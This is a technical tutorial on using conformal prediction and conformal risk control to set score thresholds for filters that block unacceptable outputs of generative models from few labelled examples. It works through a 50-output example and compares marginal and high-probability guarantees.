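# Setting thresholds on generated outputs from few labelled examples with conformal prediction

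## What does it mean to calibrate a constraint on generated outputs?

A generative system, such as a language model that drafts replies to customers, will produce some outputs that nobody should see. A common safeguard scores every output and blocks those that score too high. Calibrating the safeguard means using examples that people have judged to choose the cut-off, so that the share of bad outputs getting through stays below a level the user set in advance. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing that cut-off. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998 to put reliable error margins around a model's predictions. Researchers have since adapted it to deciding whether to release a model's output.

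Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that conformal prediction's basic guarantee holds for any underlying model, even a very poor one, and even when the sample is small. This makes the method useful to someone who has a few dozen judged outputs and no budget for thousands.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of constraint

A **violation** is an output that a labeller judges unacceptable under a stated criterion, such as a summary containing a false claim or a reply with instructions for making a weapon. Someone has to write down the criterion before labelling starts, because labellers with different ideas of "unacceptable" will produce different labels and therefore different cut-offs. A **score** is a number that a system assigns to an output. It may come from a separate classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or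 the generator's own probabilities. In the worked example below, a higher score means that a violation is more likely.

The system releases an output if its score is at or below a cut-off called the **threshold**, written λ, and withholds it otherwise, so a lower λ is stricter. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a program that translates English instructions for robots into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Each translation's score depends partly on whether the meaning survives translation back into English and partly on whether repeated attempts agree. A robot acts on the low-scoring translations, and the system abstains on the rest. The score ranks translations from least to most suspect but does not determine the cut-off, and in Wang and colleagues' words, "that boundary must come from data".

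A threshold of this sort filters finished outputs without changing how the generator writes them. The other option is to restrict the generator itself. For language models, *C-SafeGen* (2026) distinguishes guardrails, which filter, modify or reject harmful text, from "safety decoding", which limits the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one after another) that the model can choose from as it writes. Its own method falls between the two, because a guard model scores each claim as it appears and the generator rewrites any claim that scores too high.

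A constraint on the generator can also limit how far a retrained model strays from an older, safe one. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap how much more likely the new model can be than the safe model to produce any given answer. Such a cap is harder to calibrate than a filter because adjusting it changes what the model generates. Both the cap and the threshold are **scalar constraints**, which are rules on generation controlled by a single adjustable number.

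### What the user wants and what the system exposes

The user wants few violations, but the system only offers a number to set, and the user can't tell from that number how many violations it will let through. Prinster and colleagues describe this mismatch in programming terms. The user's goal is declarative (keep risk at this level), while the available controls are imperative (set this parameter to that value). Without a principled way to translate between them, the user has to learn the mapping by trial and error, which uses up labelled samples.

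OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. In OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the model flags a frame from a war film for violence at a score of 0.86 but does not flag it for graphic violence at 0.377. Yet a developer on the company's forum, in the thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, reported an image flagged for violence at 0.35. One forum post is weak evidence, and the model may have changed between the two cases, but a score in the mid-0.3s evidently doesn't mean the same thing in every category. The scores are also better at picking out some kinds of harmful text than others. On a summary measure where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI also warns that policies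 built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

Ferrer et al. (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, recommend setting thresholds relative to the scores that a particular model produces. They had language models grade answers and report their confidence. One model's confidence scores clustered between 0.7 and 0.9, with fewer than 1% below 0.6, so a cut-off at 0.5, where many people would start, would have excluded almost none of its grades.

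Calibrating a threshold means picking a cut-off that keeps violations within a limit. This is different from calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them to match observed frequencies, so that 0.3 means a 30% chance of a violation. A threshold can be calibrated even when the scores are nothing like probabilities. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a gate that reports 0.9 confidence where the true probability is 0.7. Conformal calibration compensates by moving to a more extreme cut-off, and the bound on risk still holds, but extreme cut-offs are more sensitive to noise in a small sample.

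A well-calibrated score can also be useless. Suppose one output in five is a violation and a scorer assigns 0.2 to everything. The score matches the observed frequency, but a threshold on it can only release all outputs or none. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports two prompting methods that came close to this, keeping their calibration errors low by clustering their scores near the base rate. Conversely, two of the strongest classifiers of unsafe text in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) had less reliable confidence estimates.

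A useful threshold requires a score that ranks violations mostly above acceptable outputs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that, for conformal prediction in general, the guarantee holds even if the score ranks badly, but the result is then worthless. The score also needs enough distinct values to allow a choice of thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model whose scores were 99.8% zeros and ones, which left no range for tuning. In milder cases, only a limited set of settings is reachable, which *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) calls a "coarse staircase".

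Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, found much work on inventing metrics for language models but little on choosing thresholds for them. They propose starting from the risk that the people responsible will tolerate (at most 5% hallucinated answers, for instance) and only then using labelled data to choose the threshold. Usually, someone instead tries a value, reads a few outputs, and adjusts the value until the results look right.

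### Fifty labelled outputs

The **calibration set** consists of the n labelled outputs used only to choose the threshold. If the same outputs also helped to train the scorer, it will look better on them than on new ones. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore ask for fresh examples that the model never saw in training.

In the running example, n is 50. Labellers judged 40 of the outputs to be acceptable and 10 to be violations. The table lists the violations by score, with the number of acceptable outputs that score below each one.

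| Score of the violation | Acceptable outputs scoring below it |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20 |
| 0.48 | 27 |
| 0.55 | 32 |
| 0.62 | 35 |
| 0.70 | 37 |
| 0.74 | 38 |
| 0.81 | 39 |
| 0.86 | 40 |
| 0.91 | 40 |
| 0.97 | 40 |

The count rises from 35 to 37 between the violations at 0.62 and 0.70 because two of the acceptable outputs score 0.64 and 0.66.

This score is decent but far from perfect, because no threshold separates the violations from the acceptable outputs. Blocking every violation requires a λ below 0.35, which also blocks at least half of the acceptable outputs. Releasing every acceptable output requires a λ above 0.81, which also releases seven of the ten violations. The user therefore has to decide how many violations to tolerate.

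The 50 outputs are informative about the next one only if it is the same sort of thing. The formal condition is **exchangeability**, which means that the joint distribution of the data is the same in any order. If we shuffled the 50 old outputs together with the new one and removed the dates, each would be equally likely to be the new one. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains that, if no scores tie, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 51 outputs, the new one has a 1 in 51 chance, about 2%, of scoring higher than everything in the calibration set, and the same chance of scoring lower than all of it.

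Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the more familiar one that data are independent draws from a single distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes which cards can come next. Exchangeability is still easy to violate, for example by choosing suspicious-looking outputs to label, or by labelling replies to English prompts and then deploying the system in Spanish.

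### Three targets at one threshold

With λ at 0.5, the system releases the violations that score 0.35 and 0.48 and withholds the other eight. The table above doesn't show whether any acceptable outputs score between 0.48 and 0.5. If none do, the system releases 29 outputs, of which 27 are acceptable, and withholds 21, of which 13 are acceptable.

How bad is that? There are three reasonable ways to count.

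| Target | Count at λ = 0.5 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released violations as a share of all outputs | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| Violations as a share of released outputs | 2 of 29 | 6.9% |
| Violations missed as a share of all violations | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Every fraction has the same numerator, the two violations that the filter let through, but the denominators differ. The filter therefore lets through violations 4% of the time by one measure and misses one violation in five by another. A request for "at most 5% violations" is ambiguous unless it specifies the denominator.

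The share of all outputs that are released violations is the easiest to control mathematically. Give each output a **loss** of 1 if it is a violation that the system releases and 0 otherwise. The average loss over the 50 outputs is 2/50. The **risk** is the expected loss on a new output, and the **target risk**, written α, is the highest risk the user will accept. Wang and colleagues control this risk, which they call joint risk. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend it when there is a fixed limit on total harm. At 1,000 outputs a day, for example, a risk of 4% means about 40 released violations a day. However, a system can keep this risk low by withholding most outputs, even if many of those it releases are violations. A filter that released only four of the 50 outputs, two of them violations, would also have an average loss of 2/50,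 although half of what its users saw would be violations.

Measured as a share of released outputs, that filter's error rate is 50% (2 of 4). This is also the error rate that readers of the released outputs experience. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer this measure for systems that may decline to answer, arguing that anyone can see whether the system answered but may not know whether the answer is right. Bai and Jin consider an average over deployed cases the natural choice when only low-risk cases should be deployed. An error rate among released outputs is harder to calibrate, because changing λ changes both the numerator and the denominator.

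The share of violations missed measures how well the filter detects violations. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a version of it, the missed-attack rate, and pairs it with the share of harmless queries that pass. The pairing is sensible because a filter that blocks everything misses no attacks. In the running example, 27 of 40 acceptable outputs (67.5%) pass. Feldman and colleagues also use a miss rate, for a warning system on a small drone. They show flights to a person who stops any that look unsafe, and they calibrate on the unsafe cases alone, which may number only about 25.

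The three rates also respond differently to how common violations are. Violations make up 20% of the calibration set but might make up only 2% of live traffic, perhaps because the team chose difficult prompts to find enough violations to label. If the score distributions for violations and acceptable outputs stay the same, the filter still misses 20% of violations, but released violations fall to 0.4% of all outputs and about 0.6% of released ones. A calibration set enriched with violations can therefore support a claim about the miss rate while giving quite wrong answers for the other two targets.

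All of these rates are calculated from outputs that someone has already read, but the user cares about the ones nobody has read. Choosing the highest threshold whose count looks acceptable favours thresholds that happened to do well on this particular set. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured this effect for errors as a share of released outputs. They simulated a detector and chose the highest threshold that stayed within a 5% limit on 200 calibration points. On new data, the detector exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. In the running example, a user with a limit of 4% of all outputs would find that λ = 0.5 exactly meets it, with no allowance for chance in which 50 outputs were in the set.

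## How does conformal prediction turn labelled outputs into a threshold?

Conformal prediction accounts for chance by treating the next output as one more member of the calibration set. The next violation is as likely as any labelled violation to have the lowest score in the group, which is enough to calculate how often a violation will score below a given threshold.

### Where the method came from

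The argument from symmetry goes back to *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a 1998 paper posted online in 2013. The paper uses support-vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with a boundary that depends on only a few of them, called support vectors. Its procedure tries both labels in turn on a new, unlabelled example and refits the machine each time.

Suppose that giving the new example one of the two labels makes it one of 40 support vectors among 801 examples. If that label were right, the new example would be as likely as any of the other 800 to be among the 40, a chance of 40/801, or about 5%. The procedure therefore rejects the label and reports 95% confidence in the other one. Gammerman and colleagues compare being wrong at that confidence level to winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair lottery.

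They tried the method on handwritten 2s and 7s, with 800 digits for training and 100 for testing. Their own classifier, designed to maximise confidence, made five errors, while an ordinary support-vector machine made one. So they kept the support-vector machine's predictions and attached their confidence measure to those. Conformal prediction is still added to whatever model supplies the predictions.

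Trying every label means refitting the model each time, which is impractical for a large model. The split version, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, fits the model only once. The user builds the score on one part of the data and calibrates on another. For a model that predicts house prices, the user could take 99 sales the model had not seen, sort the errors by size, and give each new prediction a range of plus or minus the 90th smallest error. The true price then falls inside the range at least 90% of the time, averaged over the sales that might have been in the calibration set. In general, for n calibration examples and an error rate of α, the user takes the error at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

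### The rank argument

A filter on generated text uses the same idea at the other end of the ranking, because it misses the violations with low scores. Suppose the user wants to miss at most 10% of violations. The threshold for this target depends only on the ten violations, not the 40 acceptable outputs.

If the next violation and those ten are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new violation has a 1 in 11 chance of taking each place when all 11 are sorted by score. Setting λ just under 0.35, the lowest of the ten scores, makes the filter withhold every output that scores 0.35 or higher. The filter then misses the new violation only if it scores below all ten others, which has a 1/11 chance, or 9.1%.

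With λ just under the second-lowest score, 0.48, the new violation gets through if it takes either of the two lowest places, so the chance rises to 2/11. In general, for m labelled violations and a λ just under the k-th lowest score,

P(the filter misses the next violation) = k / (m + 1).

The user needs this to be at most α. The largest k that qualifies is ⌊α(m + 1)⌋, where the half-brackets now mean rounding down. Here ⌊0.1 × 11⌋ = ⌊1.1⌋ = 1, so the user sets λ just below 0.35. On the calibration set, this threshold releases 20 of the 40 acceptable outputs and none of the violations.

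The "+ 1" in the formula matters most when m is small. Without it, the formula would allow one miss in ten, or 10%, and λ could be set just under 0.48. A threshold chosen that way would miss the next violation with a probability of 2/11, or 18%, which is nearly twice the limit.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scorer works or how the scores are distributed. Ties can only lower the chance of a miss, because the filter withholds any output whose score equals the threshold. But the scorer must not have been trained on the ten violations. If it had, they would probably score higher than new ones, making the threshold too high and the real miss rate greater than 1/11.

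The guarantee also covers only violations, so the 1/11 is the chance of a miss given that the next output is a violation. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, similarly calibrates on a subset, for a system that answers a question with a set of candidate answers sampled from a language model. If none of the samples matches the reference answer, no threshold can bring the right answer into the set. For one of the guarantees, Azizi therefore calibrates only on questions where some sample matched, and that guarantee holds only for such questions.

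Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction amounts to a hypothesis test on each new case. For the filter, the hypothesis is that the new output is a violation like the ten labelled ones. The output's p-value is one plus the number of labelled violations that score no higher than it does, all divided by 11. An output scoring 0.30 has a p-value of 1/11, which is below 0.1, so the filter rejects the hypothesis and releases the output. An output scoring 0.40 has a p-value of 2/11, so the filter withholds it.

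With ten labelled violations, the only available miss rates are multiples of 1/11. A user who would tolerate a 15% miss rate therefore gets the same threshold as one who would tolerate only 10%, because 0.15 × 11 and 0.10 × 11 both round down to 1. The gap between the target and the actual rate shrinks as more violations are labelled. Without ties, it is always less than 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of labelled violations.

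The bound of 1/11 is a **marginal guarantee**, which averages over possible calibration sets as well as new violations, so an unlucky calibration set can yield a worse threshold. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* notes that guarantees of this kind have one parameter, the error rate, whereas guarantees about a fixed rule usually need a second, the probability that the rule achieves its stated accuracy.

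### Controlling risk over all outputs

The rank argument handles a yes-or-no event on a single kind of output. A user may instead want to limit released violations as a share of all outputs, or to give serious violations more weight than minor ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to these cases.

Each output i has a loss L_i(λ), which depends on the threshold. The method places two main requirements on it. The loss must be **monotone**, which for the filter means that raising λ can never reduce it. It must also never exceed a known maximum, B. The 0-or-1 loss for released violations meets both requirements, with B = 1, because a higher λ can only release more of them. **Conformal risk control** then takes the highest λ for which

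(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 outputs, of which n are real and one is an invented worst case. Angelopoulos and colleagues define λ so that larger values are stricter, so their formula gives the lowest suitable λ, but the proof is the same in either direction.

1. Imagine that the 51st output has already arrived and has a label. Let λ* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 51 outputs is at most α. The user can't compute λ* without that label, but the proof only needs λ* to exist.
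2. The method's own threshold is never higher than λ*. The method charges the 51st output the full B, and the output's true loss can't exceed B. Any threshold that passes the method's check would therefore pass a check on the true losses too.
3. Because the loss is monotone, the 51st output's loss at the method's threshold is no greater than its loss at λ*.
4. The value of λ* depends on which 51 outputs are in the group and not on their order. By exchangeability, the 51st output is equally likely to be any member of the group, so its expected loss at λ* is the group's average loss there, which is at most α. By step 3, its expected loss at the method's threshold is at most α as well.

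Step 3 and the guarantee both require that the loss never decrease as λ rises. The theorem also requires that the loss not jump upwards exactly at the chosen threshold, so λ is set just below a violation's score rather than equal to it.

With 50 labelled outputs and α = 0.1, a threshold that releases k of the labelled violations must satisfy (k + 1)/51 ≤ 0.1. This means k + 1 can be at most 5.1, so the largest allowed k is 4. The fifth-lowest violation scores 0.70, so we set λ just below that. The filter then releases 37 of the 40 acceptable outputs and four violations.

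For a yes-or-no loss, the invented worst case adds almost exactly the right amount of caution. The filter can't go wrong by releasing an acceptable output, so we can treat every acceptable output as having an infinitely high score. The rank argument then applies to all 51 outputs. Simple counting would allow k = 5, because 5/50 is 10%, and would set λ just under 0.74. The filter would then err on the new output whenever it ranked among the six lowest, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%, as long as violations are common enough to fill those six places.

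The same correction applies to the user with a limit of 4% of all outputs. By counting alone, that user could release two violations and raise λ to just under 0.55, but the average risk of choosing λ this way is 3/51, or 5.9%. Under conformal risk control, the user can release only one violation, since 2/51 is 3.9%, and sets λ just under 0.48.

B has to be the largest possible loss, even if no labelled example has reached it. Suppose that labellers graded violations by severity, on a scale where the most harmful output would get a loss of 1, and gave all ten violations 0.5. The condition becomes (0.5k + 1)/51 ≤ 0.1, which allows k = 8 and a λ just under 0.91. The threshold is much looser because the violations are milder. The added example still contributes 1 to the numerator, because the next output could be more harmful than any of the labelled ones.

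Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on how cautious the method is. When scores don't tie and violations are common enough for the limit to matter, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below α. In one of their experiments, a model marked the pixels of an image that showed a polyp in the gut. Calibrated on 1,000 images to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels, it missed 9.87% on average over 1,000 random splits of the data. In another, a model listed the objects in a photograph. With 4,000 calibration images and the same target, it missed 9.96% on average. These averages are very close to the limit, but the calibration sets were 20 and 80 times the size of the one here. For n = 50, the expected loss could be as much as 2/51, or almost four percentage points, below the limit.

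### Why one set of labels gives both 0.35 and 0.70

Both calibrations used the same 50 outputs and a target of 10%, but one threshold is twice the other. The table shows the guarantee that each value of λ would give under the two targets.

| λ just under | Violations released | Acceptable outputs released | Bound on share of violations missed | Bound on released violations as share of all outputs |
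|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 1/11 = 9.1% | 1/51 = 2.0% |
| 0.48 | 1 of 10 | 27 of 40 | 2/11 = 18.2% | 2/51 = 3.9% |
| 0.55 | 2 of 10 | 32 of 40 | 3/11 = 27.3% | 3/51 = 5.9% |
| 0.62 | 3 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 4/11 = 36.4% | 4/51 = 7.8% |
| 0.70 | 4 of 10 | 37 of 40 | 5/11 = 45.5% | 5/51 = 9.8% |
| 0.74 | 5 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 6/11 = 54.5% | 6/51 = 11.8% |

The two thresholds differ mainly because one limit is a share of all outputs and the other is a share of violations. One output in five is a violation, so a limit of 10% of all outputs allows up to half of all violations through. This is a much looser filter, and with λ just under 0.70 a new violation has a 45% chance of getting through. The stricter target, missing at most 10% of violations, is equivalent to a limit of 2% of all outputs. The condition (k + 1)/51 ≤ 0.02 then gives k = 0, which puts λ just under 0.35 again.

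The rest of the gap between the thresholds comes from the added example. It is one case in 11 when only violations count and one in 51 when every output does, so it uses up 9.1 of the 10 percentage points allowed for missed violations, but only 2 of the 10 allowed for released violations as a share of all outputs. Simple counting, without the added example, would have set the thresholds just under 0.48 and 0.74. Including it widens the gap from 0.26 to 0.35.

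The proofs assume that α is fixed before anyone looks at the scores, so they don't support the bound in a row picked from the table because it releases enough acceptable outputs. A similar problem arises in *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide how many answers a language model should sample for each training problem. The system sets its error rate according to how many calibration problems the model can currently solve, then uses the same problems to set the thresholds. The paper recommends setting the error rate on one half of the calibration set and the thresholds on the other. Its reported results come from the unsplit version, but splitting changed the number of samples for fewer than 4% of problems. That calibration set had 200 problems, which was enough to halve, but someone with ten labelled violations has too few to split and would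 do better to write down α before labelling starts.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The best possible calibration result is a threshold at which none of the labelled outputs incurs any loss. Even then, the invented worst case contributes B/(n + 1) to the average. With B = 1, the condition can only hold if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, which means that

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A target of 10% therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples, a target of 5% needs 19, and a target of 1% needs 99.

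Which labelled outputs count as examples depends on the target. If the limit is on released violations as a share of all outputs, every labelled output counts, and 50 of them can support any target down to 1/51, just under 2%. If the limit is on the share of violations missed, only violations count. If one output in five is a violation, a team would have to label about 95 outputs to find 19 violations and about 495 to find 99. If only 2% of outputs were violations, the team would have to label about 950 and 4,950.

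Meeting the minimum number of violations makes the guarantee valid, but changing one label can still move the threshold substantially. The running example has one more violation than the 10% minimum, and its threshold depends entirely on the output that scored 0.35. If the labellers decided that output was acceptable after all, nine violations would remain, which is still enough, and k would still be 1. But λ would jump to just under 0.48, and the filter would release 28 of 41 acceptable outputs instead of 20 of 40.

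With fewer labelled violations than the minimum, the method has to withhold every output. With eight labelled violations and λ just under their lowest score, the chance of missing the next violation is 1/9, or 11.1%, which is over the 10% target. Lowering λ further, for example to half of the lowest score, might meet the target in practice, but this isn't guaranteed because the method assumes nothing about how the scores are spread. If the scores of violations ranged over many powers of ten close to zero, the next one would fall below half of the lowest score almost as often as below the lowest score itself.

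When no λ meets the condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore tell the user to take the strictest λ available. A filter then releases nothing, and the range in the house-price example includes every possible price. Neither result is useful, so the user has to label more examples or accept a higher α.

When the calibration set is too small, the rank in the standard formula, ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, is greater than n. Fayyazi and colleagues cap the rank at n in their definition, which means using the most extreme labelled score. This is inconsistent with their theorem, which states the full guarantee for any error rate between 0 and 1. Once the cap takes effect, the rank argument gives an error rate of 1/(n + 1) when scores don't tie, whatever rate the user asked for. With ten labelled violations and a target of missing 1% of violations, a capped formula would set λ just under 0.35, and the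 actual miss rate would be 1/11, about nine times the target.

This error doesn't affect their own thresholds, because with 200 calibration problems and an error rate of at least 5% the rank never exceeds 191. But someone who used the formula with a few dozen labels could get a plausible threshold and no warning that the guarantee no longer holds. Ilia Azizi correctly sets the threshold to infinity whenever the rank exceeds the number of calibration examples, so the system returns every answer it has sampled. The equivalent for a filter is a λ below every possible score.

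## How much does the guarantee say with only a few dozen labels?

In the running example, conformal risk control set λ just under 0.70 and bounded the average risk over possible calibration sets at 5/51, or 9.8%. The user has only one of those sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that calibrating twice on fresh data will give thresholds with different error rates. With 50 labels, the two rates can easily differ by several percentage points.

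### The spread around the average

For a yes-or-no loss, we can work out the spread exactly if the outputs are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie. There is a cut-off score at which released violations would make up exactly 10% of all future outputs. We don't know its value, but each labelled output has a 10% chance of being a violation that scores below it.

The method puts λ just under the fifth-lowest violation. The risk is above 10% if this λ is above the unknown cut-off, which happens only if four or fewer of the 50 labelled outputs are violations scoring below the cut-off. Each output independently has a 10% chance of being such a violation, so the probability of four or fewer is 43%.

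The same calculation works for any other risk level, so it gives the whole distribution of the true risk, which is Beta(5, 46). In general, Beta(a, b) describes where the a-th smallest of a + b − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1 will fall, and its mean is a/(a + b). By the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the mean here is only 0.2 percentage points below the target. The spread is much larger than that gap. The true risk exceeds 15% in about 11% of calibration draws. It exceeds 17.4% in one draw in 20 and is below 4.0% in another one in 20. (The distribution applies up to the overall violation rate, about 20% here, because no threshold can have a higher risk than that.)

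The general result comes from Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. If λ is just under the k-th lowest of n scores, then

P(true risk > x) = P(at most k − 1 successes in n trials, each with probability x),

which is the same as saying that the risk follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, derives the same distribution for a problem in engineering design, where the engineer may discard a few of the sampled constraints. The discarded constraints play the role of the released violations.

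The formula also applies to the stricter calibration, which used only the ten labelled violations and set λ just under 0.35. The share of violations missed follows Beta(1, 10), which has a mean of 9.1%. But the share exceeds 10% in 35% of draws, and it exceeds 20% in 11% of draws.

The next table shows how the spread depends on n for a 10% target. For these three sizes, (n + 1)α is a whole number, so the mean risk is exactly 10%.

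| Labels (n) | Distribution of true risk | Standard deviation | Chance that risk exceeds 10% | Chance that risk exceeds 15% | Level exceeded in one draw in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(2, 18) | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| 99 | Beta(10, 90) | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% | 14% |
| 999 | Beta(100, 900) | 0.9 points | 49% | below 0.001% | 11.2% |

As the number of labels grows, the probability that the risk exceeds the target rises towards one half, because the method is designed to keep the average risk at the target and the distribution becomes more symmetrical. The excess itself gets smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many labels.

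Exchangeability isn't enough for these calculations. Suppose a batch holds 51 outputs and labellers judge a random 50 of them. The order is exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee covers the last output. But the 50 labelled outputs determine which one is left, and the filter either errs on it or doesn't, so the risk given this calibration set is 0 or 100%, not near 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws for results of this kind. If a team labels five replies to each of ten prompts, its 50 labels aren't 50 independent draws.

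A marginal guarantee can hold even if the method fails completely on some calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for full conformal prediction, the older version that refits the model for every candidate label. They construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the method covers none of the future cases, and otherwise covers almost all of them, so average coverage still meets the guarantee. The score is deliberately contrived, and the split version used here can't fail in this way when the data are independent.

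### A promise about one threshold

A user who calibrates once and then runs the filter for a year may want a **high-probability guarantee**, meaning that the true risk of the chosen threshold is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Vovk calls this training conditional validity, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) calls it calibration-conditional coverage.

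To get such a guarantee for one fixed threshold, we can use an exact binomial test. We suppose that the threshold is unsafe, with a true risk above α, and calculate how likely we would be to see as few released violations as we did. If the probability is at most δ even for a risk of exactly α, we reject the supposition and accept the threshold.

With n = 50 and α = δ = 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

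| Violations released among 50 | Probability of so few if the true risk is 10% | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | yes |
| 1 | 3.4% | yes |
| 2 | 11.2% | no |
| 3 | 25.0% | no |
| 4 | 43.1% | no |

The user can therefore release one labelled violation, whereas conformal risk control allowed four. In the running example, λ falls from just under 0.70 to just under 0.48, and the filter releases 27 of the 40 acceptable outputs instead of 37. Choosing λ by rank is safe because the permitted number of violations depends only on n, α and δ. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one that passes needs further justification.

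The last probability in the table, 43.1%, is also the chance that the conformal threshold's risk exceeds 10%, because both come from the same binomial formula. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a high-probability threshold is a conformal threshold with a stricter nominal target. Here, setting the target of conformal risk control to 4% instead of 10% would give the same λ.

The average risk of the new threshold is 2/51, or 3.9%, which may seem too cautious for a limit of 10%. Part of the caution comes from counting violations in whole numbers. Allowing one violation gives a failure probability of 3.4%, well below the permitted 10%, while allowing two would give 11.2%, just above it. With 52 labels, the user could allow two violations. Allowing four would require 78 labels.

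The user could instead keep λ just under 0.70 and accept a weaker guarantee. From the Beta(5, 46) distribution, the risk at that threshold is at most 15.4% with 90% confidence. For the filter calibrated on ten violations, with λ just under 0.35, the corresponding bound on the share of violations missed is 20.6%.

The difference between the two guarantees shrinks as the calibration set grows. Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, write the conformal risk control rule as a requirement that the observed risk be at least (B − α)/n below the target α. With 50 labels, B = 1 and a target of 10%, this margin is 1.8 percentage points. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the margin for a high-probability guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 labels and the same target, conformal risk control would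 let the user release 99 labelled violations, and the exact test with δ = 0.1 would allow 87.

Which guarantee makes sense depends partly on how often someone calibrates. If a company uses the conformal rule to calibrate 100 separate filters, one for each client, with 50 labels each, the average risk across filters will be close to 9.8%, and the total number of released violations will be about what the company expected. But about 43 clients will have a filter whose risk is over 10%, and about 11 will have one over 15%. The marginal guarantee is therefore reasonably informative for the company, but much less so for a single client.

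### Why some tests need five times as many labels

With no released violations at all, the exact test accepts a threshold if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For α = δ = 0.1, this takes 22 labels, since 0.9²² is 9.8%. **Hoeffding's inequality**, which people often use for the same purpose, adds a margin to the observed average loss:

observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.

If the observed risk is zero, the condition becomes n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which is about 115 (strictly, 116).

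Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so its margin has to be wide enough for a loss that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which has the highest possible variance, 0.25. But a yes-or-no loss with a risk of 10% has a variance of only 0.09, and the probability of a long run without a violation is much lower than Hoeffding's bound. Each clean label multiplies the exact test's probability by 0.9 but Hoeffding's bound by e^(−0.02), or about 0.98, so the bound needs many more labels to fall to 0.1.

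The gap widens for stricter targets, because the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/α with the exact test and as 1/α² with Hoeffding's inequality. The table gives the fewest labels that can support each target if no labelled violation gets through. The last two columns use δ = 0.1.

| Target risk | Marginal guarantee | Exact binomial test | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 116 |
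| 5% | 19 | 45 | 461 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 11,513 |

When the target is the share of violations missed, only labelled violations count. The running example has ten, which is enough for a marginal guarantee at 10% but not for a high-probability one, however low λ is. The high-probability guarantee would need 22 violations, which means labelling about 110 outputs.

Hoeffding's inequality is also very loose for the conformal threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version that bounds the probability that the risk exceeds the target by a given amount. In the running example, it puts the chance of a risk above 15% at no more than 78%, while the exact chance is about 11%. For a few dozen yes-or-no labels, the exact test is the better choice, and it takes one line of code.

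### Bounds for graded losses

The exact binomial test only counts violations, so if labellers give some a loss of 0.5 and others a loss of 1, the test has to treat them all as 1. Hoeffding's inequality accepts graded losses, but with 50 labels its margin is 15 percentage points, so it can't guarantee a 10% target even if all 50 losses are zero. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares Hoeffding's inequality with two methods that adapt to the observed losses.

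The **empirical Bernstein bound** uses the variance of the observed losses in place of the worst case. In Kotte's version, the upper bound on the risk is

observed risk + √(2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

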